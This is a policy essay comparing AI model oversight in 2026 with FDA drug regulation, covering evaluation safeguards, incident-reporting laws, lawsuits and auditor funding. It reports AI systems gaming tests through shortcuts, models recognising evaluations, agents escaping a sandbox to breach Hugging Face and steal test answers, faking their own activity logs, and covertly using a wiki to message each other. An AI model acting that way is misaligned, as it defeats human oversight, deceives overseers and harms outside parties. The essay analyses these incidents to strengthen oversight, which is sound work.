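President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled the signing. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. He had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back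 Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

The order that he signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept the review voluntary but cut it to 30 days at most. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, sets a capability threshold using classified tests of models' hacking and other cyber skills. A developer can ask whether its model is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that need time to strengthen their defences. The order's model-review section cannot be used as authority for compulsory licensing, so only Congress could require approval.

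Members of the House of Representatives were already working on bills. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft Great American AI Act the best federal plan so far for the safety of advanced AI. But Bullock thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act. It would make developers publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks by the day of release, and licensed outside organisations would also check the largest developers. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That is about 66 times the maximum daily fine for a missing trial result. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed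 an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model. It was introduced days after OpenAI disclosed an incident involving two of its models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

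These are mostly emergency powers. They would let the government stop a model it knew to be dangerous, but would not require a developer to prove anything to an official before release.

### The August framework

By early August the White House had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House showed the framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* reported the contents, citing people who heard them at the meetings.

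The framework applies to closed models, meaning those whose developers do not release the weights, that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a risk to national security. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration participate, and no single office is in charge.

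Open models are exempt, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. This spares many small developers, but it leaves out the models for which a check before release matters most, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, whereas the developer of a closed model can add safeguards later or switch the model off.

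The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that only the big companies had read the rules. The test questions should stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them. But this doesn't justify hiding who qualifies for a review or how the review works. The FDA keeps a lot of company data confidential and still publishes long guides to the evidence it expects.

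| | Drug approval by the FDA | AI framework of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must apply? | Any company that wants to sell a new drug | Nobody, but developers of advanced closed models can volunteer |
| What must the company prove? | That the drug works and its benefits outweigh its harms | Nothing |
| Who runs the tests? | The company, and the FDA rechecks its data | The developer, and government staff can test the model themselves |
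| How long is the review? | Usually 6 to 10 months, after a two-month initial check for entirely new drugs | Up to 30 days |
| Who can refuse? | The FDA | Nobody |
| What if the review is late? | The drug stays off the market | The developer can release the model |
| What is public? | The legal standard, guidance, reviews of approved drugs, many trial results and some letters of refusal | The June order and whatever the developer publishes |

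Hassett's comparison with an FDA drug does not describe the White House's 2026 framework, which is weaker even than the drug law of 1938, under which an objection from the FDA stopped the sale. A developer can be told that its model is dangerous and release it the next day. It would probably hesitate, because it would be ignoring a government warning and could face lawsuits if something went wrong.

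### A power to refuse

In September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would go further. It would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and it would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reported these terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing a Reuters story based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The negotiators had not published a text, and they were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

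A government that can refuse to approve a model can misuse that power. A president could delay a model from a company that had criticised him, or speed up approval of a friend's model. Drug companies have some protection against this because the law sets the standard of proof and FDA scientists write reviews that others can often read. Even so, senior officials approved aducanumab over a statistician's objections.

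AI reviewers have less protection. CAISI's previous director, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days. The terms "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" are vague enough to justify almost any decision. These weaknesses do limited damage under the voluntary framework, although officials help choose which companies get the valuable favour of early access to new models. They would matter much more if officials could block releases. The right to go to court would help only if the law gave judges a clear standard to apply, and Carpenter and Ezell's work suggests that nobody yet knows how to write a good one for catastrophic risks.

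The Senate draft also seems to leave the burden of proof with the government, which would have to judge a model unsafe before blocking it. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse a drug simply because the evidence is too weak. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

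## Checks on the test itself: which drug safeguards suit AI capability evaluations

Officials will judge AI models mainly by capability evaluations, whether or not Congress lets them block a model, and developers run most of those evaluations themselves. Suppose a developer reports that its new model broke into 8 of 50 practice networks, well below its capability threshold of 25. An official who has only that sentence knows about as much as a doctor who has read only the summary of a journal article. With a drug, the FDA could compare the result with the plan the company filed before the trial and rerun the analysis from participant-level data, and until recently it would also have expected a second trial. Each of these safeguards has a counterpart for AI, but some work better than others.

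### Fixing the test in advance

The sponsor of a drug trial preregisters it by naming the main endpoint before anyone knows the result. An AI developer could likewise send a dated plan for its evaluation to a public register or, if the details are dangerous, to a government testing body. The plan would have to fix at least five things, because each can change the score.

| What to fix | What the developer could do if it decided later |
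|---|---|
| Tasks | Drop the ten networks that the model found easiest, calling them unrealistic |
| Number of attempts | Report the score after one try per network, though it allowed ten |
| Tools and budget | Take away the program that scans a network for weak points, or stop each try after an hour |
| Scoring | Count a break-in only if the model also copied a particular file |
| Model version | Report the score of a copy from before the last month of training |

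In the plan, the developer should also state what result would change its conclusion. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) included this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, companies and civil society, and cited Merck's handling of Vioxx as one reason for strict reporting. Under the standard, a developer reports which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what would prove its overall conclusion wrong, and whether it had preregistered those conditions. It also reports the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the time allowed for interpreting the results before release.

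A developer can apparently meet STREAM's preregistration item by stating that it didn't preregister anything. STREAM grades the report, not the test, so a weak test with a full description would score well. The description is still useful because it lets readers see that the test was weak.

Most published results fall far short of this. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models from all kinds of AI tests, not just tests for danger. In 96.5% of cases, the source left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The paper's Evaluation Cards put published results into a common format, but they rely on separate preregistration systems to record decisions made before a test.

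A date stamp on a registered plan gives less protection in AI evaluations than in drug trials. A drug trial has no results until patients have taken the drug, but a developer can run a capability evaluation over a weekend, look at the score, and then register the plan that produced it.

Researchers who use AI models as measuring tools can reword the instructions until the model gives the answer they want. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, registered a plan before the model they would test existed. They built two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written reviews in a set of scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was none. In the other, models compared two days of people's food diaries, and the later day had fewer calories about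 half the time.

On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered 11 set-ups, the scoring rules and a rule for deciding which future models would count. Seven of the set-ups had produced a false result on the previous model, but only one of them still did on the first eligible model released afterwards. Across 20 models, the method would have stopped about 73% of the false results.

A developer could do something similar by registering its plan before it finishes training the model. Salvador's blueprint for approving models includes a step like this. But the study's tricks mostly exploited quirks of one model that the next did not share, whereas allowing one try instead of ten lowers any model's score. The developer would also know roughly how its previous model did, so it could pick tasks it expected the new one to fail.

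Preregistration would stop a developer from choosing among results, but the developer could still plan a weak test, run it, and truthfully say that it followed the plan. To prevent that, someone with the expertise to object has to read the plan before the test begins, as FDA staff can with a trial protocol.

### Reading the transcripts

A test transcript is the closest counterpart to a drug trial's participant-level data. It records what the model wrote during an attempt, the commands it ran, the replies it received and often its reasoning. It is better in one way, because software records it automatically, whereas a trial doctor has to judge whether a faint counts as dizziness.

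Reading transcripts can greatly change a result. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that it can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of the model GPT-5.4. The raw score implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

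That correction made the model look less capable, but other corrections make a model look more capable. A model may fail because it refused the task, a file was missing or the scoring program rejected a correct answer. A summary score doesn't distinguish these failures from a lack of ability.

Individual records can also expose simple mistakes. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude. It judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because METR's own tests of the model supported it.

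AI tests may produce too much material for people to read. One British government test allowed a model 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is roughly 150,000 pages, about twice as many as the patient forms from Study 329, though much of it is the same text reread by the model. Reviewers would need to search the records with software. METR already does this, and its *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating.

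### What outside reviewers have seen

The FDA gets participant-level data because a company can't sell its drug without supplying them. METR has no such power, so it negotiates with each developer. It takes no payment for this work, although developers give it free use of their models.

The terms of outside evaluations varied a good deal during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored the models. The companies couldn't veto the report, but they could redact their own information. They could also withdraw partway through without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a company left after seeing an unwelcome finding, which is the same problem that arises when a drug sponsor can abandon an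 unregistered trial.

METR disclosed these limits and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR could also test the model for ten business days and see its reasoning. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but made no redactions.

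Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have expertise and hold no shares in the company they assess. In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team examined internal measurements from training and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

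The assessment coincided with a dispute over a "below threshold" claim. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses this threshold when its models are improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI's own work is a plausible cause of the speedup.

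In August Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate just under two but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

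The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty. METR's main published estimate, from later data, was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With data like these, "below two" and "above two" are both weak claims. A plan written in advance could have specified which indicator counted and what the company would do if the interval included the threshold. Access to the private report was valuable because it revealed doubts that the company had left out of the public version.

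Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. A subpoena would bring the process closer to drug regulation, in which officials see all the evidence even though the public doesn't.

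### Levels of assurance

Because access varies so much, saying that outsiders have checked a model can mean very different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels to make such claims more precise.

| Level | What the auditors can offer | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly findings about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
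| 2 | A view of the whole company, with more internal information and less reliance on its word | The near-term goal for leading developers |
| 3 | Greater confidence, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Confidence that the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

METR's autumn work at Anthropic looks closer to level 2 than to level 1, though METR did not test the unreleased models itself. The FDA doesn't reach level 4 either, since it approved Zolgensma without knowing that someone had manipulated the mouse data. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR and other groups that do such assessments, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they also say how little assurance current audits can give.

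Two proposals for secure access address the main objection to sharing records, which is that secrets might leak. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, an AI system could summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to share directly, but auditors would still need to see at least a sample of the originals to check that the summary left nothing out.

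Access to raw records is technically well suited to AI. There are usually no patients to identify, and a developer can copy the files in minutes. But developers are not obliged to hand them over. The European Medicines Agency's pilot had the same weakness because it was voluntary.

### Running the test again

A government that doubts a capability evaluation can ask for the model and run the test itself, often within days, whereas repeating a drug trial would take years and cost millions. It can also use an identical copy of the model for every attempt, while no two groups of patients are exactly alike.

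A government rerun may be the strongest of the three safeguards because it depends least on the developer's honesty. The government would have its own result, however many unfavourable runs the developer hid. A government team could also repeat the attack on all 50 practice networks, whereas FDA inspectors visit only a few of a drug trial's sites. A developer that expected a rerun would have little reason to slant its results.

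The team should first repeat the test exactly, to find out whether the reported score is right. It should then change the test, because an exact copy of a weak test gives the same reassuring result, just as two drug trials with the same flaw can. The team could use new networks, better tools and more attempts to find out whether the conclusion depends on the developer's choices.

Few evaluation results are repeated independently. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of the model and test pairs they studied, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The organisations may have used different set-ups, so these differences don't necessarily mean that anyone cheated. But a second score is hard to interpret unless both testers record their settings. When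 METR changed its tasks and software, it announced the change and tested the models again so that readers could still compare them.

Some governments already test AI models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests on leading models, as its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company has given US and British government testers access at various stages of development. When AISI examined GPT-5.5, its experts found a single way to bypass the model's safeguards, and it worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The industry's Frontier Model Forum also accepts that outside evaluators can help confirm that a developer's own tests work.

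To repeat tests routinely, a government would need:

- the version of the model that the developer means to release, with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible
- tasks of its own that the developer has never seen
- enough computing power, and staff who can get the best out of a model
- time to finish before the release
- the right to publish its conclusion without the developer's approval

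Staff may be the scarcest of these. Models soon outgrow old tests, so testers must keep writing harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities in AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a government's testers are less skilled than the developer's, they could confirm a false reassurance.

### Where a model differs from a tablet

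A developer usually wants to show that a dangerous ability is absent. That is much harder than showing that a drug works, because a poor test also produces a negative result.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a network on each try. If the developer tests it once on each of 50 networks, there is a 60% chance that every try will fail. A criminal who makes 300 tries at one network has a 95% chance of getting in. If each try costs $20, the average break-in costs $2,000, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI therefore recommends that testers consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

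The number of tokens a model can use in each attempt also matters. When AISI raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says a score in such a case shows only the least that a model can do. A low score can resemble a failed trial of a drug given at half its effective dose.

Testers can partly guard against this by giving the same tasks to people with known skills, and STREAM asks developers to report such a comparison or explain why they didn't make one. If professional hackers with the same tools also fail on most of the practice networks, the test is probably too hard to reveal a danger.

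Developers also keep changing their models after testing them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Because tests are cheap to repeat, a developer could rerun the main ones automatically after every important change.

A model can also score well from memory if a test's tasks or answers appear in its training data. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this exaggerates the risk and gives the developer an excuse to dismiss a high score. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks, and checking whether a model can recite details of a task before solving it. However, keeping tasks private makes it harder for outsiders to judge their quality.

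Some results are too dangerous to publish. For example, a full account of how a model helped design a virus could help someone make it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give such details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in its report instead. This is reasonable if the body has seen the transcripts and can say if it disagrees.

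Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently, as patients in an unblinded trial may. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by suggesting that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of this kind, compared with none in the control condition. This makes its good behaviour less reassuring, and repeating the test wouldn't help unless the new version looked more like ordinary use.

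### One claim through every check

Suppose a developer's model got into 8 of 50 networks in a run that allowed one try per network, with basic tools and the model's safeguards switched on. In another run, with better tools and no safeguards, the model got into 15, but the developer left that run out of its report. Both runs used a copy of the model from three weeks before the end of training.

A reviewer reads the transcripts of the reported run. The model refused to attack 12 of the networks, and the developer counted these as failures. In two of the eight successes, the model had found a password that the testers had left in a file. The model also got into three other networks, but the scoring program missed these successes. That makes 9 successes in 38 real attempts, or about 12 in 50 if the refused networks were no harder than the rest. The corrected score is about 50% higher than the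 reported one, but still far below 25.

A government team then tests the finished model with the better tools, no safeguards and ten tries per network. Suppose 20 of the networks are too hard for the model, and it has an even chance of breaking into each of the other 30 on each try. One try per network gives about 15 break-ins, as in the run the developer left out. Three tries give about 26, and ten give nearly all 30. The model is above the threshold, although the developer didn't invent any data.

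| Flaw in the claim | Preregistered plan | Transcripts | Government rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer left out the run that scored 15 | Stops it from choosing between runs afterwards | Reveal it only if the developer hands over every run | Gives a result that doesn't depend on either run |
| It allowed one try per network | Lets outsiders object before the test | Show it, but not what more tries would do | Measures the effect of more tries |
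| It counted refusals as failures | Can rule this out | Reveal it | Avoids it by switching the safeguards off |
| It miscounted some successes | Little help | Reveal it | Corrects it, if the team does its own scoring |
| It tested an earlier copy | Reveals it, if the plan and the report both name the version | May reveal it | Tests the finished model |
| It chose networks unlike those that criminals attack | Lets outsiders object before the test | May suggest it | Repeats the flaw unless the team brings its own networks |
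| The model recognised the test and held back | No help | May reveal it, if the reasoning mentions a test | Repeats the flaw unless the new test looks real |

The rerun does best, but it wouldn't settle the matter alone. The developer could reply that its threshold of 25 was meant for single tries, and that the model scored only 15 on that measure. Unless someone had recorded the number of tries when the developer set the threshold, the government could answer only with its own opinion of how persistent a hacker is likely to be.

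## Checks after release: incident reports, lawsuits and funding in AI oversight

Even a good capability evaluation will miss some dangers. Adverse event reports and lawsuits reveal some of what drug trials miss. AI now has both, but the reporting laws are so new that their first serious test came in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off and the models confined to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The San Francisco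 news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had found a shared message board, and that 700 joined the attack.

California already had a law on reporting AI incidents. In August a state emergency official told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

### What developers must report

The law is California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

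- Someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

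Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so only the last kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought it unclear whether the models had deceived anyone, and doubted that the breach showed a higher risk of catastrophe. In late August an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That strengthens the case that the models deceived someone, but the finding came about two weeks after the state official had said the law didn't apply. Under SB 53, a developer needs the results of an investigation to know whether it has to report an incident.

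New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law use the same definition. They allow less time, according to the statute on the New York State Senate website and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

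The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027 | In force |
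| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

California and Illinois cut the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

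The European code requires much more than California does. Developers must report a serious cyberattack by a model even if nobody is hurt. They must also update each report every four weeks and explain the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. A Californian report has to give only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

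OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to do so, but might not cover future incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and MLex (2026) reported that lawyers and legislators were unsure how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a test. By October, the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over such escapes, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

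European penalties are also far higher than California's. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is up to $600 million. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, and only if its annual revenue is above $500 million.

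All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident or decides that one has happened. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and filled it with about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web reported that outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it. OpenAI also filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived, so the public can't tell whether it was on time.

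### How drug reports compare

Drug companies must report serious, unexpected harms within 15 days, the same limit that AI developers have in California. But a drug company must report even a single patient's case, and nobody has to show that the drug caused the harm.

As with dabigatran, the number of reports means little without the number of users. A chatbot's developer knows how many people use it, but the victims of a hack may never have used the model. For hacks, a better measure would be the number of hours agents spent working with access to other people's computers, and usually only the developer has that figure.

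Reports also need a comparison group when the harm is common even without the product. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot. At roughly the American suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the rate by 5%, it would cause 700 more deaths, and no collection of individual reports would reveal them. A developer could do better than most drug companies by first giving a new version to randomly chosen users, then comparing how often they and users of the old version show signs of distress.

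Hacks are easier to trace to their cause, because the logs from a single breach can show what the model did at each step, unless the model has tampered with them.

The FDA publishes its database of adverse events, so outsiders can search it. California exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 it will publish only anonymised, combined information each year. This approach suits a database with a million entries, but other developers would learn very little from a yearly notice that two unnamed developers had incidents. Some details have to stay secret because they could help attackers, but that is a reason to delay or edit a report, as regulators do with clinical study reports, rather than withhold it.

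Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal a dangerous ability or a security failure, even if nobody has been hurt. Developers could send the less urgent reports in batches. In September, OpenAI itself asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets round security controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI's trigger would have covered the Hugging Face case, and it is better than California's because a developer can apply it without first deciding whether the model deceived anyone.

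### Could a lawsuit expose a suppressed test?

American states and families have sued OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT. In the best-known family case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that the chatbot encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch the model before a rival's. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Newspapers had already reported the shortened tests, but in discovery the parents' lawyers can ask for the test plan, the results and the emails about the launch date.

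These suits are about harm to users, so the lawyers will mostly want tests of how a chatbot treats people in distress. A hidden test of a dangerous capability would be harder to uncover. The invented developer, for example, reported 8 break-ins out of 50 and left out a run that scored 15. Suppose criminals use its model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues.

The hospital would first have to find out which model the criminals used. It would also have to persuade a judge that the developer owed it a duty of care, even though the hospital was not a customer and criminals did the damage. American courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime unless the company could have foreseen it. The missing run would help to prove that the developer could have foreseen this one, but the hospital can't demand it until the judge lets the suit go ahead.

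The new state laws don't make this easier. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and neither the New York nor the Illinois law lets injured people sue for violations, according to IRMI and the Daily Herald. California's law on companion chatbots does let injured users sue, for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

Hugging Face would have a simpler case than the hospital, because OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the attack. A state can also investigate even if no injured person sues. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the breach. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for important records, but Mission Local reports that they have had little success.

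Discovery also works only if the records still exist. A company must keep relevant documents once it expects a lawsuit, but before then it can delete a great deal. SB 53 requires developers to keep, for five years, unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but this wouldn't preserve the records of a run that those documents don't mention. The European code preserves records better, because signatories must keep detailed descriptions and results of their required evaluations for ten years after a model goes on the market.

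The fear of lawsuits can discourage testing. A developer might reason like the Bayer official who noted that the company couldn't hand over bad news it didn't have. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about reporting duties that apply only when a company has assessed a risk. The remedy is to require developers to run certain tests and keep the transcripts, so that they can't protect themselves by avoiding tests.

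None of this would help much in a catastrophe. The Vioxx lawsuits revealed hidden deaths after the drug had left the market, and an AI disaster might be over in days. The prospect of damages is also a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

### What federal preemption would do

The draft Great American AI Act would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to a document from one sponsor's office, the bill would turn the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into federal standards, and state attorneys general could still enforce those standards.

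The hospital's suit would probably survive, because it relies on a general duty of care that applies to every business. But the developer would argue that a suit over how it tested a model amounts to a state rule on development. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about pesticide labels in *Durnell*. If a judge accepted the developer's argument at the start of the case, the hospital would see no documents. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence that protects liability suits, as it did for over-the-counter drugs.

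### Who pays for the checks

The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied, for free, about $400,000 worth of computing services used to investigate the Hugging Face breach. That is less than a tenth of the fee for one drug application. The investigators used an OpenAI model to read the agents' 70,000 messages. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

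As with the FDA's fees, the terms of the inquiry mattered as well as the money. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it depended on the company for access and did not control the questions. OpenAI limited the inquiry to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, though the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the breach.

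Some developers pay their evaluators directly. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer never asks it to be. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared developers' practices and found that Google DeepMind paid outside testers but did not name them, and that the company's own staff wrote up the results. OpenAI had the final say on what its system cards included from outside evaluations.

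In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the change in payment mattered by itself, but the whole package could be copied for AI.

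New laws in Illinois and California should keep out unqualified or obviously conflicted auditors, but they would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of those that remain. From 2028 Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Two California laws signed in September 2026 provide for certified testing organisations and a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

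Public bodies don't rely on developers for contracts, but they do need staff. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, who can also trigger an investigation by warning the Commission about a specific risk.

A levy could pay for more staff. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its disclosure rules, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, and Illinois will charge similar fees. Neither levy seems meant to pay for independent tests, but a government could use one for that too. If four developers shared the cost equally, each would provide a quarter of the money, whereas one application fee is about 0.3% of the FDA's base fee revenue. A single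 developer could therefore have much more influence over its regulator than any drug company has over the FDA.

A levy would work best if the law fixed each company's share and the regulator chose the evaluators, the questions and the dates. Developers could comment in public like everyone else but, unlike drug companies, should not get to renegotiate the terms every few years.

### Staff who report problems

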